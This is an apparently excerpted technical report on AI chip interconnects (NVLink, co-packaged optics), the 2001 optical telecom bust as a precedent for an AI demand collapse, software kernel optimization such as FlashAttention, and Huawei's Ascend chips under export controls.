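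## Links between chips: NVLink, co-packaged optics and the 2001 telecom bust

The largest AI models need far more chips than one package can hold. GPUs in the same rack exchange data over a scale-up interconnect, whose fast links let them work as one machine. They reach the rest of the datacenter over a slower network. AI companies now pay for most of the progress in both. The optical parts in these networks come from an industry that lost most of its telecom sales after 2000, and that bust is the closest historical test of what would happen if AI demand collapsed.

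### Splitting a layer across eight GPUs

Companies split a model across GPUs when it doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, or when they want answers sooner. The GPUs then have to exchange results many times for every token.

Two successive weight matrices that turn 10,000 numbers per token into 40,000 and back into 10,000 contain 800 million weights in total. Processing 1,000 tokens with them therefore takes 1.6 trillion FLOP, which one Rubin GPU can do in 91 microseconds at its FP8 peak.

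If eight GPUs share the work, each stores an eighth of both matrices. It calculates 5,000 of the 40,000 middle numbers and uses them to calculate a partial sum for every output. This takes 11 microseconds. The GPUs then add their partial sums together. Each GPU holds 10 million of them, or 20 million bytes at two bytes per number. It sends an eighth of them to each of the other seven GPUs, adds what it receives to the eighth it kept, and sends the finished results to the other seven. In total, each GPU sends 35 million bytes.

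NVIDIA lists NVLink 6, Rubin's scale-up interconnect, at 3,600 GB/s per GPU. Half of that bandwidth is for sending, so the exchange takes 19 microseconds, longer than the arithmetic takes. The last row of the table replaces NVLink with one ordinary 800 Gb/s network port per GPU, which sends 100 GB/s.

| Setup | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Communication (microseconds) | Total (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
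| One GPU | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Eight GPUs, NVLink | 11 | 19 | 31 |
| Eight GPUs, network ports | 11 | 350 | 361 |

With NVLink, eight GPUs finish about three times as fast as one. Over the network, they take four times as long as one.

In this kind of split, communication takes

(N − 1) × C ÷ (W × F)

times as long as arithmetic, where N is the number of GPUs, C is each GPU's peak speed, W is the link's speed in one direction and F is the width of the middle layer. The number of tokens cancels out. Serving more users at once therefore doesn't help here, although it does help when memory is the bottleneck.

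Software can hide some of the delay by sending early results while the GPU is still calculating the rest. Perfect overlap would cut the total with NVLink from 31 microseconds to 19. Rubin also has a feature called counted writes, which reduces the work a GPU does to check that data from another GPU has arrived.

### NVLink from the P100 to Rubin

The table uses published specifications, with matrix-unit speeds for every chip after the P100.

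| GPU | Year | NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | FP16 FLOP per byte of NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 160 | 130 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 420 |
| A100 | 2020 | 600 | 520 |
| H100 | 2022 | 900 | 1,100 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,800 | 1,390 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3,600 | 1,110 |

NVLink bandwidth grew 22-fold in ten years, or about 37% a year, while FP16 speed grew 190-fold. Rubin improves the ratio of link bandwidth to compute at 16 bits but worsens it in FP8, where it does 4,900 FLOP per byte of link bandwidth, compared with 2,800 on the B200.

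Nvidia's specification page reportedly lists 3,000 GB/s for Rubin instead of the 3,600 GB/s the company announced. At that speed, the exchange in the example would take 23 microseconds instead of 19.

Nvidia plans to raise the scale-up bandwidth of a whole rack from about 130 TB/s in Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s in the later Feynman generation, according to *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026).

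### Why Nvidia went from eight GPUs to 72

Until Blackwell, Nvidia usually sold GPUs in servers of eight, and NVLink connected only the GPUs inside each server. In Blackwell and Rubin racks, NVLink connects 72 GPUs.

The larger group mainly helps mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Suppose a model has 256 experts and uses eight per token, and each GPU is generating text for 64 users.

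| | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Users served at once | 512 | 4,608 |
| Experts stored on each GPU | 32 | 3 or 4 |
| Average tokens per expert | 16 | 144 |

Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, but in the larger group it reads only a ninth as many expert weights from memory, because each expert it stores processes nine times as many tokens. It also has more memory left for users' conversations.

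If a company spread the experts over nine ordinary servers, 64 of the 72 GPUs would be outside any given server, so about 89% of the traffic between tokens and experts would have to use the slower network.

### Where copper runs out

The links inside Nvidia's racks are copper cables. Electrical signals weaken as they travel through copper, and faster signals weaken more quickly. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold drop in power. This loss is proportional to the cable's length, so if one metre loses 10 dB, three metres lose 30 dB and leave a thousandth of the power.

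Doubling the data rate on a wire shortens its reach. At NVLink's current speeds, copper works over a metre or two, which is one reason Nvidia packs its 72 GPUs so tightly. DIGITIMES's *What Nvidia and Broadcom's CPO bets reveal about the future of AI* (2026) predicts that the coming 3.2 Tb/s connections will reach copper's limits. Optical fibre loses less than 1 dB per kilometre, so connections between racks already use light. Huawei also uses optical links to join racks of Ascend chips into one scale-up system.

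Most optical links use pluggable modules, small devices that slot into the front of a network switch. The switch chip sends an electrical signal across the circuit board to the module. A signal processor in the module cleans up the signal, and a laser and a modulator turn it into pulses of light. Another module at the far end turns the light back into an electrical signal.

By NVIDIA's figures, an electrical signal loses 22 dB crossing the circuit board, which leaves less than 1% of its power. Co-packaged optics put the parts that convert between electricity and light in the same package as the switch chip. This cuts the loss to about 4 dB, which leaves about 40% of the power, and the link no longer needs a separate signal processor.

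Co-packaged optics also needs fewer lasers. Slides from NVIDIA (2025) show eight lasers per 1.6 Tb/s in a pluggable module and two in the co-packaged design. The two lasers shine continuously, and tiny silicon rings beside the switch chip modulate their light to carry the data.

### How much power co-packaged optics saves

Nvidia advertises a 3.5-fold gain in power efficiency and says the new design uses as little as 9 watts, which implies about 30 watts for a pluggable module. Other estimates are similar. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects energy savings of more than 50%, with many developers aiming for 80%. 许's *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货* reports savings of up to 70% for Broadcom's switch.

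These percentages apply only to the optics. If each GPU has one 1.6 Tb/s connection to a network with three levels of switches, the network needs about six modules per GPU, one at the GPU's end and five in switches. Replacing the five switch modules saves 105 watts. For a GPU that draws 1,000 watts, this cuts the combined power of the GPU and its optics by about 9%.

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 105 watts costs only about $370 over four years, so the main benefit is room for more GPUs at sites with a fixed power supply. According to Nvidia's slides, the optical modules at a large AI site use 40 megawatts, and a 3.5-fold reduction would free about 29 megawatts.

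### Switches on sale in 2026

Nvidia sells two lines of switches with co-packaged optics. Quantum-X Photonics uses InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers and AI clusters, and has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. Spectrum-X Photonics uses Ethernet, the standard datacenter network, and its larger version has 512 ports of the same speed. Both connect racks to each other, so they don't replace NVLink.

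Lockwood reports in *Spectrum-X Photonics* that the cloud company Lambda put Quantum-X Photonics into production alongside GB300 racks in June 2026. NVIDIA calls Lambda's newest site the first large deployment of co-packaged optics. The cluster has more than 10,000 GPUs, according to a broker's note summarized in 中财网's *英伟达Q3营收翻倍 CPO规模化落地引爆光互联机会* (2026).

Nvidia says Spectrum-X Photonics is in full production and lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as its first adopters. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* treats the naming of five manufacturing partners as a sign that the technology is maturing, because it had long worked in demonstrations but been hard to make in volume.

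Volumes still appear to be low. In July, Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reported TrendForce's finding that Nvidia was shipping the Spectrum-X switch to selected partners, while Broadcom continued limited shipments of Bailly, its 51.2 Tb/s switch. According to 许, few suppliers can make the optical parts with good yields, new silicon photonics factories take a long time to build, and AI processors compete for the same advanced packaging. DIGITIMES expects the market to grow 142% a year from 2026 to 2030, a 34-fold increase from a small base.

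Reliability is harder to judge. Nvidia advertises ten times the resilience of pluggable modules, and fewer lasers should mean fewer failures. But a technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, while a fault inside the switch package could put the whole switch out of service. Nvidia reduces this risk by keeping the lasers in replaceable modules. The Quantum-X switch has 18 of these, each serving eight ports, so one bad module can still affect eight connections. 许 reports that Meta and other large cloud companies have validated Bailly in deployment. That is encouraging, but confirming a tenfold improvement will require failure rates from several years of use.

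Optics may reach scale-up links next. SemiAnalysis reports that large cloud companies are already committing to suppliers. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to reduce manufacturing costs by using the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches. Nvidia has also invested in several companies that supply its optical parts.

Few buyers outside AI will need these technologies soon. Scientific supercomputers use NVLink and InfiniBand, but they are a small market. Ordinary cloud datacenters buy many optical modules, but pluggable ones serve them well. Nvidia reported in November 2026 that datacenter products brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue, or 93%.

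### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s, phone companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre to carry internet traffic. Laser Focus World's *How the mighty hath fallen* (2003) attributes the bubble partly to forecasts that traffic was doubling every three months. Traffic grew, but the phone companies' revenues stayed flat or fell. According to Lightwave's *2003 promises higher component revenues* (2003), the companies built the networks but the customers didn't come.

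Component makers suffered the most. During the boom, equipment makers had ordered twice as many parts as they needed, for fear that a missing $20 part would hold up a system worth millions. When phone companies stopped buying, equipment makers had stockpiles to use up before they needed new parts. By 2002, shipments of optical components were less than a fifth of their 2000 level.

JDS Uniphase, the largest maker of fibre-optic components, shows how this affected staff and research. The figures below come from its accounts, Lightwave's *JDS Uniphase sales down 63%* (2002), Laser Focus World, and Titus's *Pivotal year for pump lasers* (2003). The company's financial years end in June.

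| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone companies' spending on optical products | $14 billion (2000) | $2.2 billion (2002) | −84% |
| Sales of telecom lasers | $5 billion (2000) | $665 million (2002) | −87% |
| JDS Uniphase's annual sales | $3.2 billion (2001) | $676 million (2003) | −79% |
| JDS Uniphase's staff | 29,000 (early 2001) | 5,500 (mid-2003) | −81% |
| JDS Uniphase's quarterly research spending | $71 million (late 2000) | $32 million (mid-2003) | −55% |

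Research spending fell later than sales. In the last quarter of 2001, JDS Uniphase's sales were 69% lower than a year earlier, but it spent only 10% less on research. It cut research deeply over the next 18 months, but in the year to June 2003 it still spent 23% of its sales on research, about the same share as the year before.

Other customers helped the company survive. JDS Uniphase (2003) reported that its communications sales fell by 58% that year, while sales of thin films, which included colour-shifting pigments for banknotes, rose by 17%. Sales of lasers for DVD players and other optical storage rose by 82% in 2002, but this demand didn't give anyone a reason to develop better telecom lasers.

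### Cheap labour against integrated chips

Before the bust, component makers competed to be first with new technology. One of their main goals was monolithic integration, building several optical parts on a single chip instead of making them separately and assembling them by hand. Researchers hoped integrated chips would eventually be small and cheap enough to connect processors inside computers.

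In *Changing Paths* (2007), Fuchs and Kirchain studied what happened to this goal when firms had to cut costs. They worked with 23 companies, did more than 100 interviews and built a cost model of each manufacturing step. Their main example is a chip that combines a laser with a modulator, the part that writes data onto the laser's light. They compared this integrated chip with the older two-chip design at 30,000 units a year, the whole market for the device in 2001.

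- In the United States, the integrated chip cost $92 less per unit, a saving of 14%.
- Moving production of the older design to East Asia saved $193.

The older design made in Asia was therefore about $101 cheaper than the integrated chip made in the United States. The companies did not think they could make the integrated chip in Asia. Even in American factories, only 2.3% of the chips worked, several days could pass without a good one, and engineers had to visit the production line several times a day. Raising the yield to 3.3% would have made the American chip competitive, but the companies lacked the time and money to do this. The market was also too small to support two factories.

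The cost of production in Asia is an estimate, because none of the companies that supplied data made these chips there. Fuchs and Kirchain applied the differences in wages, working hours and downtime they had seen in assembly plants. Wages were the largest difference, at $2.60 an hour compared with $15.

Most companies did move. JDS Uniphase, for example, was consolidating production in Shenzhen, according to its *Form 10-K*. The National Research Council's *Optics and Photonics* (2013) reports that by 2005 the five largest US-based component makers had all moved assembly to East Asia, and four had also moved some or all of their chip fabrication.

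In *Gains from others' losses*, Yang, Nugent and Fuchs (2016) tracked the patents and inventors of 28 leading US component makers. Companies that moved production offshore patented less in integration and more in everything else. Most of the inventors went to companies outside the industry and stopped working on integration. An important minority joined one company that had kept production in the United States, and that company later dominated the field.

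This is good evidence that cost pressure changed the direction of research, but weaker evidence that offshoring caused the change. The fall in demand that pushed companies to Asia also removed their customers' interest in new technology. Patent counts also give a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough.

### What continued after 2001

Much of the knowledge from the boom survived. Damask (2003) describes great advances in optical components between about 1996 and 2002, funded largely by private investment in start-ups. The companies had little reason to publish their work, but they patented it, so other engineers could learn from it later.

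Some markets also kept growing. Lightwave's *Optoelectronics industry begins restructuring* reported that work on optical links from millimetres to ten metres long expanded in late 2002 because makers of servers, routers and storage networks needed them. Lightwave also expected the Chinese market for optical components to double to $550 million by 2005.

Companies kept making transceivers, the modules that send and receive light, cheaper and smaller, improvements that customers with little money would pay for. They moved to simpler packages and agreed on common sizes and connectors, which let buyers switch suppliers. Fuchs and Kirchain found that moving assembly of one common type of transmitter to Asia saved another $31 per unit.

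The biggest technical advance was coherent transmission. Older receivers measured only the brightness of the light. A coherent receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, which lets it measure phase as well. Each pulse can then carry more bits, and a signal processor corrects the distortion that builds up along the fibre. Nortel, which was trying to leave the component business in 2002, launched the first commercial coherent system in 2008. It sent 40 Gb/s on each wavelength over fibre that phone companies had laid for 10 Gb/s.

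Coherent transmission was less vulnerable to the telecom bust than integrated lasers were, for two reasons. It was attractive after the bust because it sent more data through cables that phone companies already owned. It also depended on fast signal-processing chips, and buyers of computers and phones had paid for much of the progress in making them.

The market as a whole recovered slowly. Lightwave's figures imply that optical component revenue fell from more than $8 billion in 2000 to about $1.6 billion in 2002. Les's *Optical Components Market Sees Decline, Some Gains* reports worldwide revenue of $941 million in the second quarter of 2007, or about $3.8 billion a year. The two sources may define the market differently, but sales in 2007 were probably still less than half their 2000 peak.

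In the 2010s, cloud companies building large datacenters became major customers. Some of the U.S. start-ups that had kept working on integrated optics then found buyers. The network equipment maker Mellanox bought Kotura in 2013, and Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020. Cisco bought Luxtera in 2019. JDS Uniphase split in two in 2015, and one half, Lumentum, now makes the laser chips for Nvidia's co-packaged switches.

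Optical chips therefore reached the computer market roughly two decades after the bust, though it is hard to say how much sooner they would have arrived without it. Nvidia's approach also differs from the one Fuchs and Kirchain studied, because TSMC makes the modulators in silicon and the lasers stay on separate chips.

### How far the comparison applies to AI chips

The telecom bust was about as severe as the AI collapse considered here. Spending by US phone companies on optical products fell by 84% in two years, while a return to early 2023 levels would cut spending on AI accelerators by 94%. JDS Uniphase delayed cutting research, which fits the idea that a slowdown in chip progress might take a year or two to show.

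A collapse in AI demand would probably redirect research in a similar way. Buyers would want cheaper versions of existing products and ways to get more from the chips they own. They would be less interested in difficult new technologies with low yields, which currently include co-packaged optics. Prices would also fall, so computation per dollar could keep rising for a while even if engineering progress slowed.

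Chip companies could not save much by offshoring to countries with lower wages, because TSMC already makes most advanced chips in Taiwan and labour is a small part of their cost.

Fibre and GPUs also age differently. Fibre can last for decades, and phone companies could raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, so they needed few new cables for years. Corning estimated that the global fibre market halved in 2002, according to *Optical fiber market waits to rebound* (2003). An old GPU gets no faster, and it costs more in electricity per operation than a newer chip. A glut of AI chips should therefore delay new purchases for less time than the glut of fibre did.

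Nvidia is also much stronger financially than JDS Uniphase was. If its datacenter revenue fell by 87%, as sales of telecom lasers did, and its other revenue held steady, it would still take in about $22 billion a quarter. A $10 billion design programme would equal about 11% of a year's revenue at that rate. Nvidia could afford to continue the programme, although it might prefer to release new designs less often.

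Its optical suppliers are in a position much more like JDS Uniphase's. They are smaller, further down the supply chain and expanding for a few large customers. If AI spending collapsed, telecom and cloud companies would still buy pluggable modules, and the designs for co-packaged switches would survive. But suppliers would have little reason to keep improving yields on a product whose main advantage is saving power in very large AI clusters.

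A halt in training alone would have a smaller and less even effect. Companies running large models would still want faster NVLink connections, because they split those models across many GPUs. Demand for networks between racks would fall more, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of GPUs to exchange results constantly. A company serving a chatbot can instead run many separate copies of the model, each on one rack or a few.

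## Software that gets more from existing chips

Chips that wait for memory or for each other waste part of their peak speed. Engineers can recover some of it by rewriting the software. In several recent benchmarks, this made the same chips 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast within a few months. These gains are limited because no program can exceed a chip's peak speed.

### How much of the peak training runs use

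The usual measure for training is model FLOP utilization (MFU):

MFU = 6NT ÷ (GP)

N is the number of parameters each token uses, T the number of tokens per second, G the number of chips and P each chip's peak FLOP/s. The 6 is the number of FLOP training takes per parameter per token. Software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, but MFU doesn't count the repeated work.

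The table draws on *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), *Mecellem Models* (2026), *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and NVIDIA.

| Training workload | Chip | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style models, 2023 | A100 | 225 | 72% | – |
| Turkish language models, 2026 | H100 | 185–205 | 19–21% | – |
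| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, March 2026 | H100 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, June 2026 | GB300 | 1,648 | 66% | 33% |
| Beam, November 2026 | B300 | 473 | 21% | – |

The 8-bit column is the fairer comparison for DeepSeek-V3, which does most of its arithmetic in FP8. The March benchmark was also easier than real training, because it spread tokens evenly over the model's experts.

Even a well-written program falls short of the peak. Matrix multiplications typically take 60 to 80% of GPU time, according to *AutoKernel* (2026), and good software runs them at 80 to 90% of peak. Those figures alone would limit utilization to between 48% and 72%.

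Operations other than matrix multiplication involve few FLOP but run slowly. An A100 does 312 trillion FLOP/s in its matrix units and only 19.5 trillion on its ordinary circuits, so a FLOP on the ordinary circuits takes 16 times as long. If these operations make up 2% of the FLOP, they take about a quarter of the time.

Large runs also lose time when GPUs wait for each other or for the central processor, and when something fails. Beam's utilization was 21% in steady operation but 18% when its developers included the slow periods after restarts. Some models barely use the matrix units. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% utilization for a recommendation model in which matrix arithmetic is a small part of the work.

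### Attention in tiles

FlashAttention is the best-known example of software that raised utilization. It is a kernel, a GPU program that does one step of a model's work, in this case attention.

The standard method finishes each step of attention for the whole grid of scores before starting the next. For 8,192 tokens, the grid has 67 million entries, or 134 million bytes in a 16-bit format. The chip writes the scores to HBM, reads them back for softmax, writes the resulting shares and reads those back to mix the values. These four transfers move 537 million bytes, which takes an A100 about 270 microseconds. With vectors of 128 numbers, the arithmetic takes only 110 microseconds at peak speed.

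*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed this traffic by dividing the grid into tiles small enough to fit in memory on the processor die. This memory is roughly ten times as fast as HBM, but the A100 has only 192 kilobytes of it in each processing block.

Softmax is difficult to compute in tiles because it divides by a sum over the whole row, while the chip processes one tile at a time. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running sum and output, and rescales them whenever a later tile contains a larger score than any before it. For example, a row might have scores of 2 and 1 in one tile and 4 and 2 in the next, with corresponding values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. This example uses powers of two instead of softmax's powers of e to keep the numbers simple.

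1. The largest score in the first tile is 2, so the weights are 2⁰ = 1 and 2⁻¹ = 0.5. The sum is 1.5 and the output is 10 + 10 = 20.
2. The second tile has a larger score, 4. The chip multiplies the old sum and output by 2²⁻⁴ = 0.25, which gives 0.375 and 5.
3. The new weights are 1 and 0.25. Adding them makes the sum 1.625 and the output 5 + 30 + 10 = 45.
4. Dividing 45 by 1.625 gives 27.7, the same as calculating the whole row at once.

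The method changes the order of the work without approximating anything. It ran two to four times as fast as the best earlier software.

### Starting again on each new chip

| Version | Chip | Utilization | Delay after the chip's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 (2020) | 25–40% | 2 years |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 (2020) | 50–73% | 3 years |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 (2022) | 75%, later 85% | 2 years |
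| FlashAttention-4 (code 2025, paper 2026) | B200 (2024) | 71% | 1 year |

FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed on the H100, because it used instructions meant for the A100 and didn't calculate softmax while the new Tensor Cores were multiplying. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues' *FlashAttention-3* had two groups of threads take turns, so that one multiplied while the other calculated softmax. In one test, this alone raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion FLOP/s. The delays in the table somewhat overstate how long buyers waited for faster attention code, because Nvidia's cuDNN library already had some for the H100.

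FlashAttention needed another redesign for the B200 because Nvidia had doubled the speed of the Tensor Cores but not of the circuits that calculate exponentials for softmax. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues counted the clock cycles for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys. The multiplications take 4 × 128³ ÷ 8,192 = 1,024 cycles, and the exponentials take 128² ÷ 16 = 1,024. If the chip did one after the other, its Tensor Cores would be idle half the time.

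FlashAttention-4 overlaps matrix multiplication with the exponentials in softmax, and calculates 10 to 25% of those exponentials on ordinary multiply-add circuits, using a polynomial. The polynomial is less accurate than the chip's dedicated exponential circuit, but rounding to 16 bits hides almost all of the difference. The kernel also skips the rescaling step unless the largest score has risen enough to matter. Nvidia later eased the bottleneck on exponentials in hardware. The B300 calculates them twice as fast as the B200, and Rubin up to four times as fast.

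Attention kernels have little speed left to gain on the B200. FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, but its project page, *FlashAttention-4*, reports that newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same ideas and run at a similar speed. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, but 1.5% slower in one of the four main cases.

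Their result is also a sign of progress in compilers, the programs that translate code into chip instructions. They wrote the kernel in an extension of Triton, a language that handles much of the low-level detail for programmers. An ordinary Triton version had been 2.1 to 2.7 times slower than FlashAttention-4. FlashAttention-4's own developers switched from C++ to a Python-based language that compiles 20 to 30 times as fast, so they can try more ideas in a day.

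### Benchmarks repeated on the same chips

Attention is only one kernel, so benchmarks of whole workloads better show what buyers gain. Companies rerun MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, every few months. SemiAnalysis reruns its public benchmark, InferenceX, continuously because software updates can arrive days apart.

| Workload | Chip | Period | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, training | GB300 | 7 months | 1.5 |
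| DeepSeek-R1, generating text | B200 | 6 months | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generating text | B200 | 6 months | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, generating text | B200 | 6 weeks | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, generating text | AMD MI355X | 26 days | 110 |

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives the training speeds, 1,088 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in November 2025 and 1,648 trillion in June 2026. Nvidia itemised its improvements for the latest round:

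- Fusing kernels, so that data stays on the chip between steps, and letting the GPU run a whole training step without waiting for the central processor added more than 8%.
- Communicating during the arithmetic instead of after it added 8%.
- Sending tokens to experts more efficiently added 5%.
- Dividing the layers more evenly among the GPUs added 4%.

These gains multiply to 1.27, which matches the total gain over the last three months of the period. Nvidia gave no figure for another change, moving attention from 16 to 8 bits, so that gain was either small or overlapped with the others.

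The DeepSeek-R1 figure comes from AI Beat (2026). NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports the 9% gain on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model that engineers had already tuned well. The largest gains follow the release of a new model or chip, when the software is least optimized.

AMD's 110-fold gain is the clearest case. The day after DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, the MI355X generated 20 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) called that performance unusable and attributed most of the gain to replacing generic fallback code with proper kernels. The chip also switched from 8-bit to 4-bit weights, which can double peak speed, but even allowing for that, it must have started below 2% of its peak to gain 110-fold.

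Software can also change which chip is the better buy. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that in August 2026 the MI355X and the B200 offered similar performance per dollar on long coding sessions, until an update to vLLM, a program for running language models, put the B200 ahead.

Similar software work also speeds up other chipmakers' hardware. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) used custom kernels and a new way of dividing the optimizer's work to train models up to 1.71 times as fast on Intel GPUs.

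### Separating kernels from shorter formats

Many of these figures include gains that earlier sections credit to number formats. In one MLPerf round, for example, NVIDIA used NVFP4 for every language model it trained, so a comparison with the previous round combines the effects of the format and the software.

The gains from software and from lower precision are easier to separate in FlashAttention-3. With 16-bit numbers on the H100, it is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, and that gain comes from the kernel alone. Switching to FP8 raises its speed from 840 to 1,300 trillion FLOP/s, another factor of about 1.5, although the chip's peak speed doubles.

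The format contributes even less at 4 bits. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports at most a 1.3-fold gain over 16-bit FlashAttention-4 on the B200, although the chip's Tensor Cores are four times as fast in 4 bits as in 16. Using 4 bits for both of attention's multiplications was slower than using 16, because converting the attention weights to 4 bits lengthens the softmax step. The gain reached 1.74-fold on the B300, which computes exponentials faster.

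Some gains come from changing how the model generates text. With multi-token prediction, a model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so the chip reads the weights less often per token. PyTorch advertises a fivefold gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the GB300, but only the later of the two measurements used multi-token prediction. The gain was 2.1-fold when neither measurement used it and 2.6-fold when both did. Both figures also include a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit activations, which PyTorch says reduced accuracy negligibly.

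### Kernels written by AI

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall gain was smaller because the kernel evidently took only about a twentieth of the training time, and speeding up one part of a task saves at most the time that part takes (Amdahl's law).

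By 2026, general coding agents could write and optimize GPU kernels. AutoKernel's agent finds the kernels that take the most time, edits one, tests it, and keeps the change only if it helps. It runs 300 to 400 experiments overnight. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that wrote kernels for DeepSeek models on the B200 without any hand-written GPU code. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens, and each kernel had to pass a standard test suite for correctness before its speed counted.

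Such checks matter because a kernel can run fast and still produce wrong results. Human engineers can miss these errors too. Nvidia's engineers removed an error message that stopped one of their kernels from running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose layers were too wide for it. The kernel then ran but produced corrupted text. Shan and colleagues report that the problem went unnoticed for about a week.

Measuring a kernel's speed needs as much care as checking its correctness. *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026) compared agent-written attention kernels with FlashAttention and cuDNN. In short tests on Blackwell, the agents' version was twice as fast as FlashAttention-4, mostly because FlashAttention-4 spent time in Python before the GPU started work. The kernels themselves were nearly equal in speed. The speed-ups also shrink when the comparison uses the fastest rival in each test, which on Blackwell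 was cuDNN in 92 of 124 cases.

AI-written kernels have caught up with expert ones, and *JustGoal* (2026) and *ForgeKernel* (2026) report that theirs are faster. For attention on well-studied chips, they improve on the performance buyers already get by a few percent at most. The larger benefit is faster development, since expert teams need months to write such kernels for each new chip generation.

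### How much is left

If a workload runs at a fraction u of a chip's peak performance, better software can speed it up by at most 1 ÷ u. A more realistic limit is 0.8 ÷ u, which assumes the workload can reach 80% of peak, roughly what good matrix multiplication reaches on its own.

| Starting point | Utilization | Gain at 80% | Gain at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam on the B300 | 21% | 3.8 | 4.8 |
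| DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, 8-bit peak | 33% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| FlashAttention-4 on the B200 | 71% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

FP16 speed per dollar on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs grows 40.8% a year. At that rate, chips take about two and a half years to improve 2.4-fold and four years to improve 3.8-fold. Software could therefore provide a one-time gain equal to a few years of chip progress.

The limit depends on the model, number format and chip. For text generation, it is often much lower than 80% of peak FLOP/s because memory bandwidth determines the speed. Multi-token prediction and serving more users at once can raise the limit.

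### What a halt would do

Writing software for existing chips takes few people and no new factories. Dao wrote the FlashAttention-2 paper alone, and the FlashAttention-4 paper has five authors. Tuning a whole model takes more people. PyTorch names 34 contributors to its DeepSeek V4 work, and Shan and colleagues estimate the community's total effort at thousands of engineering hours, which is still only a few person-years. An engineer or an AI agent can test most kernels on a single GPU. Communication between chips is harder to test because some delays become serious only on clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs.

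A halt in training would probably redirect this work more than slow it. Companies would have less reason to improve the backward pass, which only training uses, and their engineers could move to text generation, where faster software lowers costs immediately. Existing models could still help by writing kernels. But with fewer new models and chips to tune, the easy gains would run out, and progress might soon slow to something like the 9% that Llama 3.1 8B gained in six months.

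A collapse in demand would also cut funding for this software. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, have each started a company and raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors would be unlikely to put in that much again. But operators who could no longer afford new chips would still want to get more from the ones they had, much as phone companies did with their fibre after 2001.

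## Huawei's Ascend chips: performance without the newest transistors

Better software can only bring a chip closer to its peak speed. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is trying to raise that peak without access to the newest factories. Its Ascend chips are therefore a test of how much number formats, memory, packaging and links can improve performance when better transistors are unavailable.

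US export controls stop TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips, keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China and ban the sale of HBM stacks there. Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3, a 7 nm-class process with 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about half the density of TSMC's process for Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by only 20%. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman Xu (2025) said he expected China to stay behind in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time.

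The Ascend 910C is good evidence of what Huawei can design for a 7 nm process, but not of what China can manufacture. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that every Ascend 910B and 910C that investigators had opened contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, and stockpiled HBM from Samsung.

### The 910C and the 950

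The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. *StrataCL* (2026) reports that each die has 64 GB of HBM, which it reads at 1.6 TB/s. The link between the dies carries at most 540 GB/s, a sixth of the chip's memory bandwidth, so each die has to use mostly its own memory. On Nvidia's B200, the equivalent link has more bandwidth than the memory.

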